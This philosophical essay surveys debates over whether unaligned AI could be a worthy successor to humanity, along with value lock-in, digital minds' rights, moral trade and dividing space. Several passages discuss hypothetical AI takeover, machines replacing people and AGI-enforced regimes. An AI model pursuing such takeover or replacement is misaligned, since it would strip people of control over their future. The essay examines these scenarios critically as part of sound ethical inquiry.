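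Hanson's respondents could have given a better answer. A Roman and a modern Londoner would disagree about slavery, but both would understand the grief at a child's funeral, because both inherited bodies that feel pain and grew up among people who loved them. A machine might have neither such a body nor such an upbringing. Its being made of metal matters only if something important is not passed on to it. Hanson's argument does count against anyone who treats biological descent as a guarantee or wants values never to change, but Yudkowsky does neither.

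Christiano sympathetically summarises a related view that he associates with Hanson and the AI researcher Rich Sutton. On this view, we should not make enormous sacrifices, or keep machines as slaves for ever, merely to make human values win, because we would not want this if we were the machines. We have also benefited from past changes in values, some of which our ancestors would have prevented. The point about slavery is powerful, but the one about ancestors is weaker because past changes, like evolution, also gave us the standards by which we approve of the result.

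Some public advocates of machine succession are blunter. Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a press report that Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk in 2015 of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. It also quotes a website of the effective accelerationists, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible: "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." They are willing to lose both, but they don't say there what they hope to gain. Page's accusation would be fair against someone who cared only about species, but not against someone who would welcome a digital successor that could love and would dislike one that could not.

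In a 2004 essay, Ben Goertzel presents humaneness as Yudkowsky's priority and expresses doubts about it. He thinks most people would want to keep their belief in God, which he considers ethically undesirable. Asking what wiser humans would want requires defining wisdom, which is difficult.

Goertzel builds his alternative in three stages. Maximising happiness alone might produce a single "universal orgasm" in which thought and individuality disappeared. He therefore adds growth, which he defines as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. But happiness and growth together could justify painlessly replacing us with something better, since we are far from maximally happy. So he also adds choice, and calls the result Voluntary Joyous Growth.

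But choice is only one of the three aims, and Goertzel says that free choice for everyone is not an absolute commandment. When two beings' choices conflict, he sides with whichever leads to more happiness and growth. Suppose a village refuses to give up its valley to a superhuman mind. If leaving the valley alone is worth 3 points for the villagers' choice, and taking it would add 10 points of happiness and growth, Goertzel would side with the superhuman mind.

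He also predicts that humaneness would not last. As an AI repeatedly rewrote itself, a large, messy network of human feelings would probably disappear, while a short, abstract principle might survive. He thinks some principles are attractors, meaning patterns that many different systems tend to fall into and then keep. But he says a lust for power is also simple and abstract enough to persist. A principle's durability therefore doesn't show whether it is worth having, and his argument gives people who care about humane values a reason to look for a better way to preserve them.

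Goertzel even imagines humanity choosing a good death once it has made itself obsolete, an idea he calls the "Tao of Speciecide". He immediately admits he is being deliberately outrageous. He says he has great affection for human beings, would never act against them, and wants to spread joy and growth without endangering them.

### Whether a love of variety comes free

Yudkowsky told his imagined opponent that the wish for a varied and joyful cosmos is itself a human value. He gives the same reply to anyone who would leave the future to beings with non-human values. The entry *Cosmopolitan value* adds that the two sides disagree about what a paperclip maximiser would do with the universe, not about whom to care for.

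Nate Soares argues along the same lines in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He does not expect a machine to enjoy itself, or to fill the future with strange minds having their own kinds of fun, unless somebody has made it care about these things.

Christiano's summary of the opposing view includes the reply that paperclips make us recoil because they are sterile, and that perhaps nothing real AI systems wanted would be so uninteresting. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* likewise suggests that many people dismiss such futures because they have a stereotype in mind. This is a fair warning against relying on one vivid example, but the worry can be serious even if paperclips aren't typical. Christiano thinks it is as accurate to compare AI systems to the companies we create as to the children we raise. We can imagine them spreading through space as our mechanical children, making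 their own kind of art, or as an automated PepsiCo that pursues its own kind of profit.

Good things could also arise as by-products. Natural selection did not value love, yet it produced people who do, so Yudkowsky's principle that valuable things come from agents who value them has at least one exception. A machine might make something for its own reasons that happens to be conscious and happy. Christiano doubts that we would get much value this way, because nobody would be trying to make the experiences good.

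### Aliens and misaligned machines

Soares expects evolved aliens to make much better use of the universe than misaligned AI would. In a comment on his post, Christiano explains that Yudkowsky's reasoning, as he understands it, is that human kindness depended on a series of accidents, such as our ancestors' inability to keep exact track of favours and kinship. Aliens might have gone through something similar, while a trained machine would not have. Christiano suggests that on this view perhaps 5 per cent of aliens would be nice, and almost no machines would be.

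He finds this unconvincing because humans, the only advanced minds anyone has observed, care at least a little about weaker creatures. Soares restates the argument in numbers to check that he has understood it. Having seen kindness once, we might start by giving it a 50 per cent chance of appearing again. The peculiarities of human history might reduce that to 10 per cent, but not to 0.1 per cent.

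One case is slim evidence, and it may be better evidence about aliens than about machines. A species might need some kindness before it could build a civilisation, since people who never trusted one another would struggle to run a school. If so, the aliens we could meet would be more likely to be kind. The same reasoning would not apply to machines, because they would inherit a civilisation without having had to build it.

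Christiano uses "kindness" to mean only a slight concern for what existing weak creatures want. Even a little could be enough, since a machine that left humanity a trillionth of the reachable stars would leave us between one billion and 100 billion of them, on Ord's figures. Christiano still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, and that it should be strongly avoided.

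Soares doubts that even humans are kind in this sense. He might spend five dollars to satisfy every fish's preferences, but not if the same money could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. A machine might similarly "help" us in a way we would regard as no better than death. Christiano answers that most people who saw that their help was unwelcome would try something else, and another commenter says that anyone afraid of doing harm could leave the aliens alone. A third commenter points out that a machine with a trillionth part of kindness might also have a trillionth part of enjoyment in exercising power over others.

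This disagreement is mostly about what would happen to humanity. Even if Christiano were right and it kept a hundred billion stars, the machine would still decide what to do with the rest.

### What would make a successor worthy

Christiano counts an AI as a good successor if he would rather hand it control than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and the future with aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so the successor's future must be worth at least that much. He guesses that unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25 per cent of the value lost by failing to align it, though more thought might move his estimate to zero or above 90 per cent. If every such future were worth either 0.9 or 0, about 28 per cent of them would have to be worth 0.9 to give an average of 0.25.

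He thinks some unaligned minds would pass, for two reasons. The first is the golden rule. We would not want aliens to destroy a promising human civilisation to improve their own prospects slightly, so we should hesitate to do the same to them. The second is a thought experiment he calls "completely insane".

Suppose we simulate a planet until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then show its members the real world and give them control. They would run on fast computers, so they could soon overtake us and might find it easier to build safe AI. If every civilisation did this, each would lose its own world but gain one in somebody else's simulation, and all of them would avoid a 10 per cent risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations would spoil the exchange by accepting a new world and keeping the old one. We would therefore test each simulated civilisation and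 release only those that would do the same for others. If one in ten passed, the project would cost ten times as much. Somebody else might be testing us in the same way, which would be a further reason to be generous.

One commenter objected that we understand alien societies so poorly that predicting their behaviour might be as hard as aligning AI. Another said that we would trust such a civilisation only because its values resembled ours, so it would already be aligned in the sense that matters. This second objection is largely about the meaning of "aligned". The example still challenges Yudkowsky's claim, because these creatures would have evolved their good values, not learned them from us, although we would have chosen the creatures by our own standards. Christiano doesn't recommend the plan. Even if we could build a good unaligned successor, he would prefer aligned AI, because it would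 leave us time to think before doing anything irreversible.

Alexander asks what features would reassure him. He would be comfortable with robots that remembered us fondly, argued about politics and made art as far beyond us as James Joyce is beyond a caveman. He would not be comfortable with an unconscious cloud of tiny machines that erased our records for their atoms. He expects something in between, and looks for three things:

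- *Consciousness.* If it vanished from the universe, he thinks the loss might be total. It may accompany any sufficiently clever information processing, or only a few kinds.
- *Individuality.* He would rather hand over to many distinct persons than to one hive mind. Millions of copies of a language model might turn out to be more like a hive than a nation.
- *Art, science, philosophy and curiosity.* Any ambitious agent will study physics, but music may be an accident of how human brains work, and an agent under strong pressure to pursue one goal might lose it.

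Some people hope to avoid the choice by merging with machines. Alexander expects this to fail, because a brain rewired enough to keep up with the machines might no longer belong to the same person. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a program could beat a program alone, but now the grandmaster adds nothing.

None of these tests measures kindness. An empire of conscious, highly individual, artistic slave owners could pass all three. Alexander comes closer with a story about aliens who are coming to kill us and take Earth. They have hopes and dreams and are more advanced than we are, but he thinks even Page would fight them. He compares us to Native Americans, whom it would be strange to call racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. In his view, aliens who violate our rights to life, liberty and property are not as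 superior as they think. He would be most willing to let AI replace us if it did not do so by force.

Others would refuse even a peaceful replacement. *Why I am not a successionist* contrasts chimpanzees evolving into humans with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. Its author would accept a worthy AI successor if extinction were nearly inevitable, but would not see it as an improvement on our actual descendants. Erik Hoel goes further in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*. He treats it as a basic moral principle that the future has worth for us only if we can recognise it as human, and asks what murder could mean to a digital mind with infinitely many copies.

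His question is a good reason to be humble about strange futures, but not to give them no value. An Ice Age hunter who visited a modern city would see no caves, campfires or hunting parties, and might pity us for having lost everything that mattered. He would be mistaken, because houses and supermarkets serve his own wish for shelter and food. Forethought published an argument that values will change dramatically over long periods anyway, so handing decisions to AIs that pursue the good only has to turn out better than a default that is likely to be poor. Dale and Saad add that human preferences are not obviously the right target for AI, since some humans are sadists. But when an AI's conclusions look alien, it is hard to know whether it is pursuing the good, and under Hoel's principle we at least don't have to guess.

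### Four possible successors

If humanity died out quietly and a distant species that had evolved long friendships and pity for strangers later settled our part of the universe, most people in this debate would be glad. Goertzel could point to the species' joy and growth, Christiano to its resemblance to us, and Alexander to the fact that nobody was conquered. Taken literally, Yudkowsky's sentence implies that this future would contain almost nothing of worth, since the species would have inherited nothing from us. He could answer that such species are rare, or that most would lack some other vital value, such as boredom. That might save his prediction, but he would also be conceding that inheritance matters only as a reliable way to get the right values.

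The case also affects how bad it would be for a machine with worthless goals to replace us. Suppose that if humanity died out and left no such machine behind, there would be a 10 per cent chance that such aliens would arrive and make the region half as good as it could be. The region's expected value would then be 5 per cent of the best possible. A machine that killed us and claimed every galaxy for paperclips would destroy that expected value as well as our own future.

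Suppose the successors are machines that want nothing but paperclips and love making them. Their lives matter, so we should not torment them. Whether they use the future well depends partly on how much of their matter they devote to happy minds. If a millionth goes into happy minds and the rest into paperclips, then on Ord's figures the matter of at least 10¹⁵ stars supports happiness. A hedonist should call that an astronomical amount of good, but also a waste of nearly all the matter. A pluralist might see little worth in delight over paperclips, however intense. Neither should count on the delight lasting, because the machines would have no reason to keep it if unfeeling equipment could make more paperclips.

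Unconscious machines that composed symphonies and built cathedrals would present the opposite problem. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore imagined two worlds that nobody could ever see, one beautiful and one ugly, and thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. Someone who agrees can find some value in the cathedrals. Yudkowsky and Alexander would find little or none, and Moore later decided that nothing is good in itself without some consciousness. The machines' lack of feeling need not matter if there is a conscious audience. We can enjoy a sunset that nobody painted, and a conscious traveller might be overwhelmed by the cathedrals. But if nobody ever saw them, it would be hard to explain to whom their beauty mattered.

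Yudkowsky gave a harder case in *Three Worlds Collide*, a story he began publishing within days of making his claim. A human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters have honour, loyalty and a sense of community, but they believe it is right to eat most of their children, who are conscious and die slowly. The Superhappies have abolished their own pain and cannot bear anyone else's. They propose a compromise in which humans would give up suffering, the Babyeaters would eat only children that could not yet feel, and humans and Superhappies would adopt a harmless version of the Babyeaters' custom. In one ending humanity submits, and in the other the crew blows up a star, killing billions of people, to cut the Superhappies off from the rest of humanity.

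Some readers say the story contradicts the 2009 claim, because neither alien species inherited anything from humans and yet both have values we recognise. The Superhappies are kind and joyful, and a hedonist might prefer their future to any that humans would build. Yudkowsky could reply that he invented aliens his readers would care about, so the story is not evidence of how often evolution produces them. This reply successfully defends his claim, which was about what is likely. But anyone who sees worth in the Superhappies' world must accept that values without a human origin can produce a worthwhile future.

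The story also shows why a recognisable value may not be enough to make a future good. The Babyeaters' loyalty is real, but anyone who counts the children's pain might think their world worse than an empty one. The Superhappies are kind in almost exactly the way Soares fears, since they would help people by turning them into something they do not want to be. Blake, a reader of the story, preferred an ending in which humans join the Babyeaters to destroy the Superhappies, arguing that we have more in common with the Babyeaters. Someone who cared mainly about the children would side with the Superhappies instead.

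## What a humane civilisation would require

To protect the future, people with good values would also need institutions that let them correct their mistakes, settle their disputes and stop anyone who controlled a galaxy from filling it with factory farms. They would have to design these institutions without knowing what the best future looks like. In Forethought's collected *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill uses "viatopia" for a society that can guide itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. He suggests that such a society would face very little risk of catastrophe, let many moral views flourish, and keep many possible futures open while people thought carefully about the major decisions.

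### Concern for minds unlike ours

Digital minds could one day far outnumber biological people, so mistreating them could be the largest moral mistake ever made. Suppose the law treats a digital bookkeeper as software, although she can suffer, hates her work and cannot leave. The firm that runs her could then legally keep her working, copy her a million times overnight and delete every copy at the end of the day, so that none could complain the next day.

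Giving every digital mind a vote would be the opposite mistake. Elections are supposed to measure how many people want something, and they cannot do this if a candidate can create more voters. In a country with 50 million human voters, a single digital citizen who doubled her number of copies every day would have 67 million after 26 days. If they all agreed with her, she would win every election from then on. A company could do the same with a digital employee it had trained to be loyal.

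We can avoid both mistakes by separating protection from political power, as we already do for children, who have a right not to be hurt long before they can vote. A digital mind could have the right not to be tortured or owned from her first day, but share one vote with all her copies. Sharing a vote would become unfair to a copy who had lived apart from the original for fifty years and was now as distinct from her as one twin is from the other. The copy could receive a full vote after a long wait, provided the country limited how many new citizens it admitted each year. That limit should apply to anyone who can multiply quickly, digital or not.

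Nobody knows which machines have minds, and if we gave rights to billions of programs that felt nothing, living people would be worse off. In his essay *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser), Carlsmith says he is still unusually open to respecting machines that may not be sentient. Because the subject is so confusing, he would rather include too many beings than too few. He doubts that our present concept of consciousness deserves the moral importance people give it. Aliens with a slightly different concept might examine our brains and decide that we lacked what mattered, and we would not want them to treat us accordingly.

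This argument better supports protections that require little sacrifice. Storing a program instead of deleting it takes few resources, so even a small chance that the program minds being deleted can justify storing it. Giving the program land on the same evidence could deprive people who certainly mind losing it. Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky advises against creating such beings until we are much better prepared. Carlsmith agrees but worries that we will need a better plan, presumably because somebody will create them anyway.

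### Time to reflect

Waiting could help with other decisions too. Supporters of a "long reflection", an idea discussed in Ord's book *The Precipice*, want humanity to make itself safe from catastrophe and then deliberate about what to do with the universe before doing anything irreversible. By Ord's figures, even a very long delay would put few galaxies out of reach.

During this period, people could live, trade and argue much as they do now, without deliberating full-time, as long as nobody sent settlers to other stars or gave a ruler permanent power. MacAskill's *How to make the future better* proposes more modest steps: delaying decisions about space, making new forms of global government explicitly temporary, and generally trying to slow the growth of AI's abilities.

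Somebody would have to enforce the delay. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson points out that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and limit competition between values. Such a power might well be strong enough to refuse to step down.

Relying on goodwill to prevent launches would probably fail. If 200 companies could launch an interstellar probe, and each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so in any year, the chance of a year without a launch would be about 13 per cent (0.99²⁰⁰). If only three governments could launch one, with the same yearly risk, a ten-year pause would have a 74 per cent chance of success. A breach would also be hard to undo. A ship travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light would need a century to catch one that had left ten years earlier at 90 per cent. If the first ship travelled at 99 per cent and the pursuer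 at 99.9, the chase would last 1,100 years.

A singleton could enforce the delay, but it may not be the only option. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, suggest that powers with different values might jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, then give those systems the means to enforce it. Such a system might have authority only to detect and stop launches, and that authority might expire after fifty years unless all the parties renewed it. This would be less dangerous than a world government, although the parties would have to trust a machine that none of them could easily overrule, and some might spend the fifty years preparing to launch when its authority expired. Since so little would be lost even in a thousand-year pause, the right length depends mainly on how long people can trust whoever enforces it.

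### Room for disagreement

People might reflect for a thousand years and still disagree. Carlsmith thinks they could live together anyway. He begins by separating two fears that the paperclip maximiser combines. One is that machines will kill us and take our things. The other is that they will gain influence and use the future for something we consider worthless.

Carlsmith imagines a sect of human beings who love paperclips. They are kind, cooperative and law-abiding, and they keep neat stacks of paperclip boxes in their gardens. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors and Mormons. But someone who cared only about producing the best outcome would have a reason to interfere with all these people, because their gardens could be put to better use. With enough power, he would also have a reason to turn the people themselves into hedonium. Carlsmith objects that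 decent people, besides wanting better things than the paperclip maximiser does, give some weight to what others want and recognise that some decisions belong to others.

Carlsmith does not think we should adopt everybody's preferences as our own, since some people are sadists. He also does not think that owning a place entitles people to do whatever they like there. Parents may not abuse their children at home, and he would forbid people to torture digital minds on their home computers. On this view, a man's neighbours should leave him alone if he fills his galaxies with paperclips, but they would have a much stronger case for stopping him if he filled them with suffering hens.

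Carlsmith then supposes that the sect is so productive and well organised that it will soon have more power than everyone else combined. It breaks no laws, and everyone else keeps an estate that is enormous by present standards, but the sect turns nearly all the galaxies into paperclips. He considers this a catastrophic waste but very different from murder, and he thinks it would not justify the violence we might use against murderers. We could compete with the sect for unclaimed galaxies, as two countries might race to settle an empty island.

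Someone who loves music and friendship may feel that tolerance means accepting defeat. Carlsmith accepts that tolerance is not enough, and that those who care about love and joy also need some power. But if a difference in values were enough to justify force, people would face either constant war or a single set of values imposed on everyone. Tolerance also has practical advantages while the parties have roughly similar power, and those who care about joy may do better to offer the sect a deal.

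### When moral trade works

*Convergence and Compromise* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, Forethought, 2025) describes a multimillionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He owns only a tiny share of the world's wealth, but he could buy most of the coins because most of their owners would rather have his money. People can also trade for moral reasons. Someone who hates littering might agree to recycle if a neighbour who cares about recycling stops littering, and both would think the world had improved.

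Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. The *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* mentions that people who think a great future must be recognisably human might also compromise with those who think it must be radically different, perhaps with other kinds of being in charge.

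Two groups can sometimes get more of what they want by sharing resources than by dividing them. If hedonists and lovers of wisdom each controlled half the universe and used their halves separately, each group would get 50 per cent of what it wants. If they instead filled the whole universe with beings 90 per cent as blissful as the hedonists' ideal and 90 per cent as wise as the wisdom lovers' ideal, each group would get 90 per cent.

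Trade achieves much less when each group wants as much as possible of one very particular thing. If the hedonists value only one kind of bliss, and wisdom spoils it, trade will get them no more than they could achieve with their original half. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with similar values may gain less from trading with each other than people with different values. For example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, and no single act of worship will satisfy both. Either could more easily reach an agreement with Claudia, who cares about the environment.

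How well trade works therefore depends partly on which moral view is correct. If a small share of resources can achieve most of what matters, people who hold the correct view can probably buy that share. If value rises in proportion to resources, trade will gain them little beyond what they could have produced with their original resources.

Threats could make matters much worse. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he pays her. Even if he pays, he will probably wish she had never existed. Suppose resources used to carry out threats do 20 times as much harm as they could otherwise have done good. If 1 per cent of all resources were used this way, the future would be worth 0.99 − 0.2, or 79 per cent of its potential. At 5 per cent, it would be worth 0.95 − 1, which is worse than nothing.

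MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied threats closely and that publishing research on them might make them more common. They are also unsure whether everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats. One possible rule would ban people from putting pressure on someone by doing anything they would have no reason to do if that person did not care about it. Under this rule, Bob could refuse to buy Alice's eggs until she treated her hens better, but Alice could not build a second farm just to upset him. Courts would often struggle to prove her motive, though a machine's motive might be easier to judge if others could inspect its reasoning.

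Concentrated power also leaves fewer moral views among the people who can trade. If one person in a million holds the correct view, about 8,000 of the eight billion people alive today hold it, but a ruling council of 100 chosen at random would have only about a one in 10,000 chance of including any of them. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* warns that power could become concentrated without a coup if automation shifts income from workers to owners of capital, because ownership of capital is far more unequal than ownership of labour. Even when power is dispersed, a majority might ban something it cares little about but that a minority values above everything else and would gladly have paid for.

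### Dividing space

What people can trade depends on what they own, and almost everything worth owning may be in space. The simplest rule is that whoever arrives first keeps what they find. This needs no central authority and rewards effort. But a country that could launch ten years before its rivals and settle 10 of the nearest 100 star systems each year would own all 100 before anyone else had left. The race could begin within the solar system. MacAskill notes in *How to make the future better* that its unclaimed resources could provide a billion times as much energy as the sunlight reaching Earth. A country or company that seized them could dominate the others without military action. The rule also favours settlers like those in Hanson's model, who care about little except staying in front.

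Giving everybody alive an equal share of the galaxies would stop ownership from going to whoever reached them fastest. But children born the day after the division would get nothing, and digital minds could claim more by copying themselves, unless copies had to divide the original's share. A public trust could address both problems by leasing galaxies instead of giving them away and sharing the rent among whoever was then alive. But it could hardly collect rent from a galaxy millions of light years away, so the settlers would have to take the terms of the lease with them and want to honour those terms.

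A third possibility is to leave some places alone as nature preserves, because untouched places may be valuable in themselves or because later generations may find better uses for them. The second reason applies mainly to nearby places, because distant stars keep burning whether or not anyone uses them, and their galaxies will eventually be out of reach. Preserving a tenth of all resources would lose a tenth of the possible value if value rises in proportion to the resources used, but almost none if value levels off early.

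Preserves that contained animals would be more controversial. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* uses deep ecologists and animal welfarists as an example of rival groups that could both gain from a bargain. They might never agree about a planet full of predators and prey, but might readily agree to protect a lifeless one.

First come, first served seems the worst of these rules, because it would settle almost everything before people had time to think. A better plan might combine a preserve near home with equal, tradable shares in the rest. A country with a one in five chance of winning everything might prefer a guaranteed fifth, especially if each additional galaxy would matter less to it, but a country confident of winning the race would probably refuse. People therefore have a reason to agree on shares before anyone knows who will win, even though they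 should wait to decide how to use them. The agreement would also have to hold once one country had pulled ahead, which may be the hardest part to arrange.

### Protection against lock-in

If settlers honoured a lease for millions of years, they would show that an institution can last that long. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically possible to preserve almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

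Regimes have fallen because leaders died, supporters changed sides, foreigners invaded or new technology changed what people wanted. AGI could help a dominant government prevent all of these. The government could store whole minds that understood its founders' intentions, correct errors in the data, and keep copies in many places. In a difficult case, it could start a fresh copy of one of those minds, explain the situation and follow its advice. Loyal machines could replace soldiers who might mutiny, and close surveillance could stop rivals from arming themselves or escaping into space.

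Finnveden and colleagues claim that lock-in is feasible, but not that it is likely. They admit that machines which kept learning might change their values, although a sufficiently cautious government could respond by stopping philosophy. The writer Holden Karnofsky used lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, he calls it one of the weakest points in his case. Hanson adds that any power based on Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so lock-in would not really last forever, but people could still suffer under a bad government until then.

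Lock-in can happen without a tyrant. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, MacAskill lists six developments that could have extremely lasting effects. AGI could enforce institutions, and a few people could come to hold most of the world's power. Settlers could spread through space. Some beings could become immortal, people could start designing new kinds of being on a large scale, and individuals could alter their own minds deeply and for good. For example, a woman troubled by religious doubts might remove her capacity for doubt and never want it back.

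A society cannot keep its options open just by avoiding decisions. If each century brought a 1 per cent chance of permanent lock-in, the chance of avoiding it would fall to half after about 6,900 years. People therefore have to protect their ability to change course, which means making some things hard to change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting and moral reflection.

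Most laws could expire unless people renewed them. MacAskill's example in *How to make the future better* is Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. But a short list of protections would be much harder to remove. It might include free inquiry, honest public records, regular changes of government, the right to leave, and a ban on creating minds that cannot reconsider what they believe.

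The list of protections could be wrong, and later generations might resent it as much as any other inheritance. But if it protects the means of finding mistakes, people can use them to find mistakes in the list itself. Someone who thinks free inquiry does more harm than good needs free inquiry to make the case. She should be able to get its protection repealed, but only slowly. Suppose repeal took three successful votes, each a generation apart, and voters had a 30 per cent chance of wrongly supporting it each time. If the votes were independent, the protection would be wrongly lost only 2.7 per cent of the time. They would be far from independent if one government controlled the schools and newspapers throughout, so the list would also have to protect schools and newspapers from such control.

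### Lewis's objection

Even carefully written protections would bind people who had no say in them. C. S. Lewis raised this problem in *The Abolition of Man*, a set of lectures from 1943 (republished online by Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2015). He argued that humanity's power over nature is really "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument". In his example, an aeroplane passenger does not fly by his own strength, and other people can refuse to carry him or use aeroplanes to bomb him.

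Power over heredity and education is likewise power over later generations. Lewis imagined one age, perhaps the thirtieth century, learning to make its descendants whatever it pleased. Those descendants might have wonderful machines, but a few hundred of their ancestors, whom Lewis called the Conditioners, would already have decided how they would use them.

Lewis did not assume that the Conditioners would be wicked. Parents and teachers have always shaped children, but they passed on standards that they believed also applied to themselves, like "old birds teaching young birds to fly". The Conditioners would be choosing which conscience to produce in others, so Lewis thought they could not use conscience to make the choice and would have only their impulses to act on. He accepted that people who understood a moral tradition from within could reform it, much as a great poet changes the language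 he loves. This resembles Yudkowsky's hope that our successors will inherit the standards by which we correct ourselves. But Lewis insisted that without a belief in objective value, all rule becomes tyranny.

In his reply, Carlsmith denies that shaping future values has to be tyrannical, even if no objective values exist. Suppose someone can create either Alice, who would love paperclips, or Bob, who would love joy, and chooses Bob. Nobody has altered Alice's brain, because she never existed. Bob is glad to be alive, and he can think for as long as he likes before he acts. Everyone's choices have causes, and Carlsmith does not see why Bob should be less free because one of those causes was another person's plan. He also thinks the Conditioners could consult their consciences after all. If we were deciding whether to make ourselves love cruelty, we could refuse because we care about what would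 happen to the victims.

This seems right about Bob, but Carlsmith recognises that it does not excuse everything. For example, a dictator might populate the future with happy copies of himself, all devoted to his regime, who would be glad to exist and have no complaints.

Lewis's objection therefore calls for limits on how people use this power. Where minds already exist, we should try to persuade them instead of rewriting them. Carlsmith considers whether people consent, understand what they are getting into and can refuse, as well as how they are influenced. He is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons. He makes an exception for defence. He would allow someone to use a dart that makes a Nazi permanently kind if nothing else would stop him from killing five children, but he would object to using it on a peaceful collector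 of paperclips. Developers who adjust an AI system's internals during training will face the same question if the system turns out to matter morally.

New minds cannot consent to how others make them, so their makers need limits that don't depend on consent. The makers should leave their successors able to question what they inherit, and should not build in loyalty to the makers. They should live under the rules they set, as the old teachers Lewis describes did. They should also give the next generation as much power to amend those rules as they had themselves, so the protections against lock-in need to be amendable too.

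Lewis could answer that we would still have shaped these people, even if we had made them able to disagree with us. But refusing to shape them would leave that to chance or to somebody with fewer scruples. Carlsmith does not think nature deserves our trust either, since it produced smallpox and parasitic wasps. A mother who teaches her daughter to argue shapes her as much as one who teaches her to obey, but the daughter who can argue is more likely to point out her mother's mistakes.
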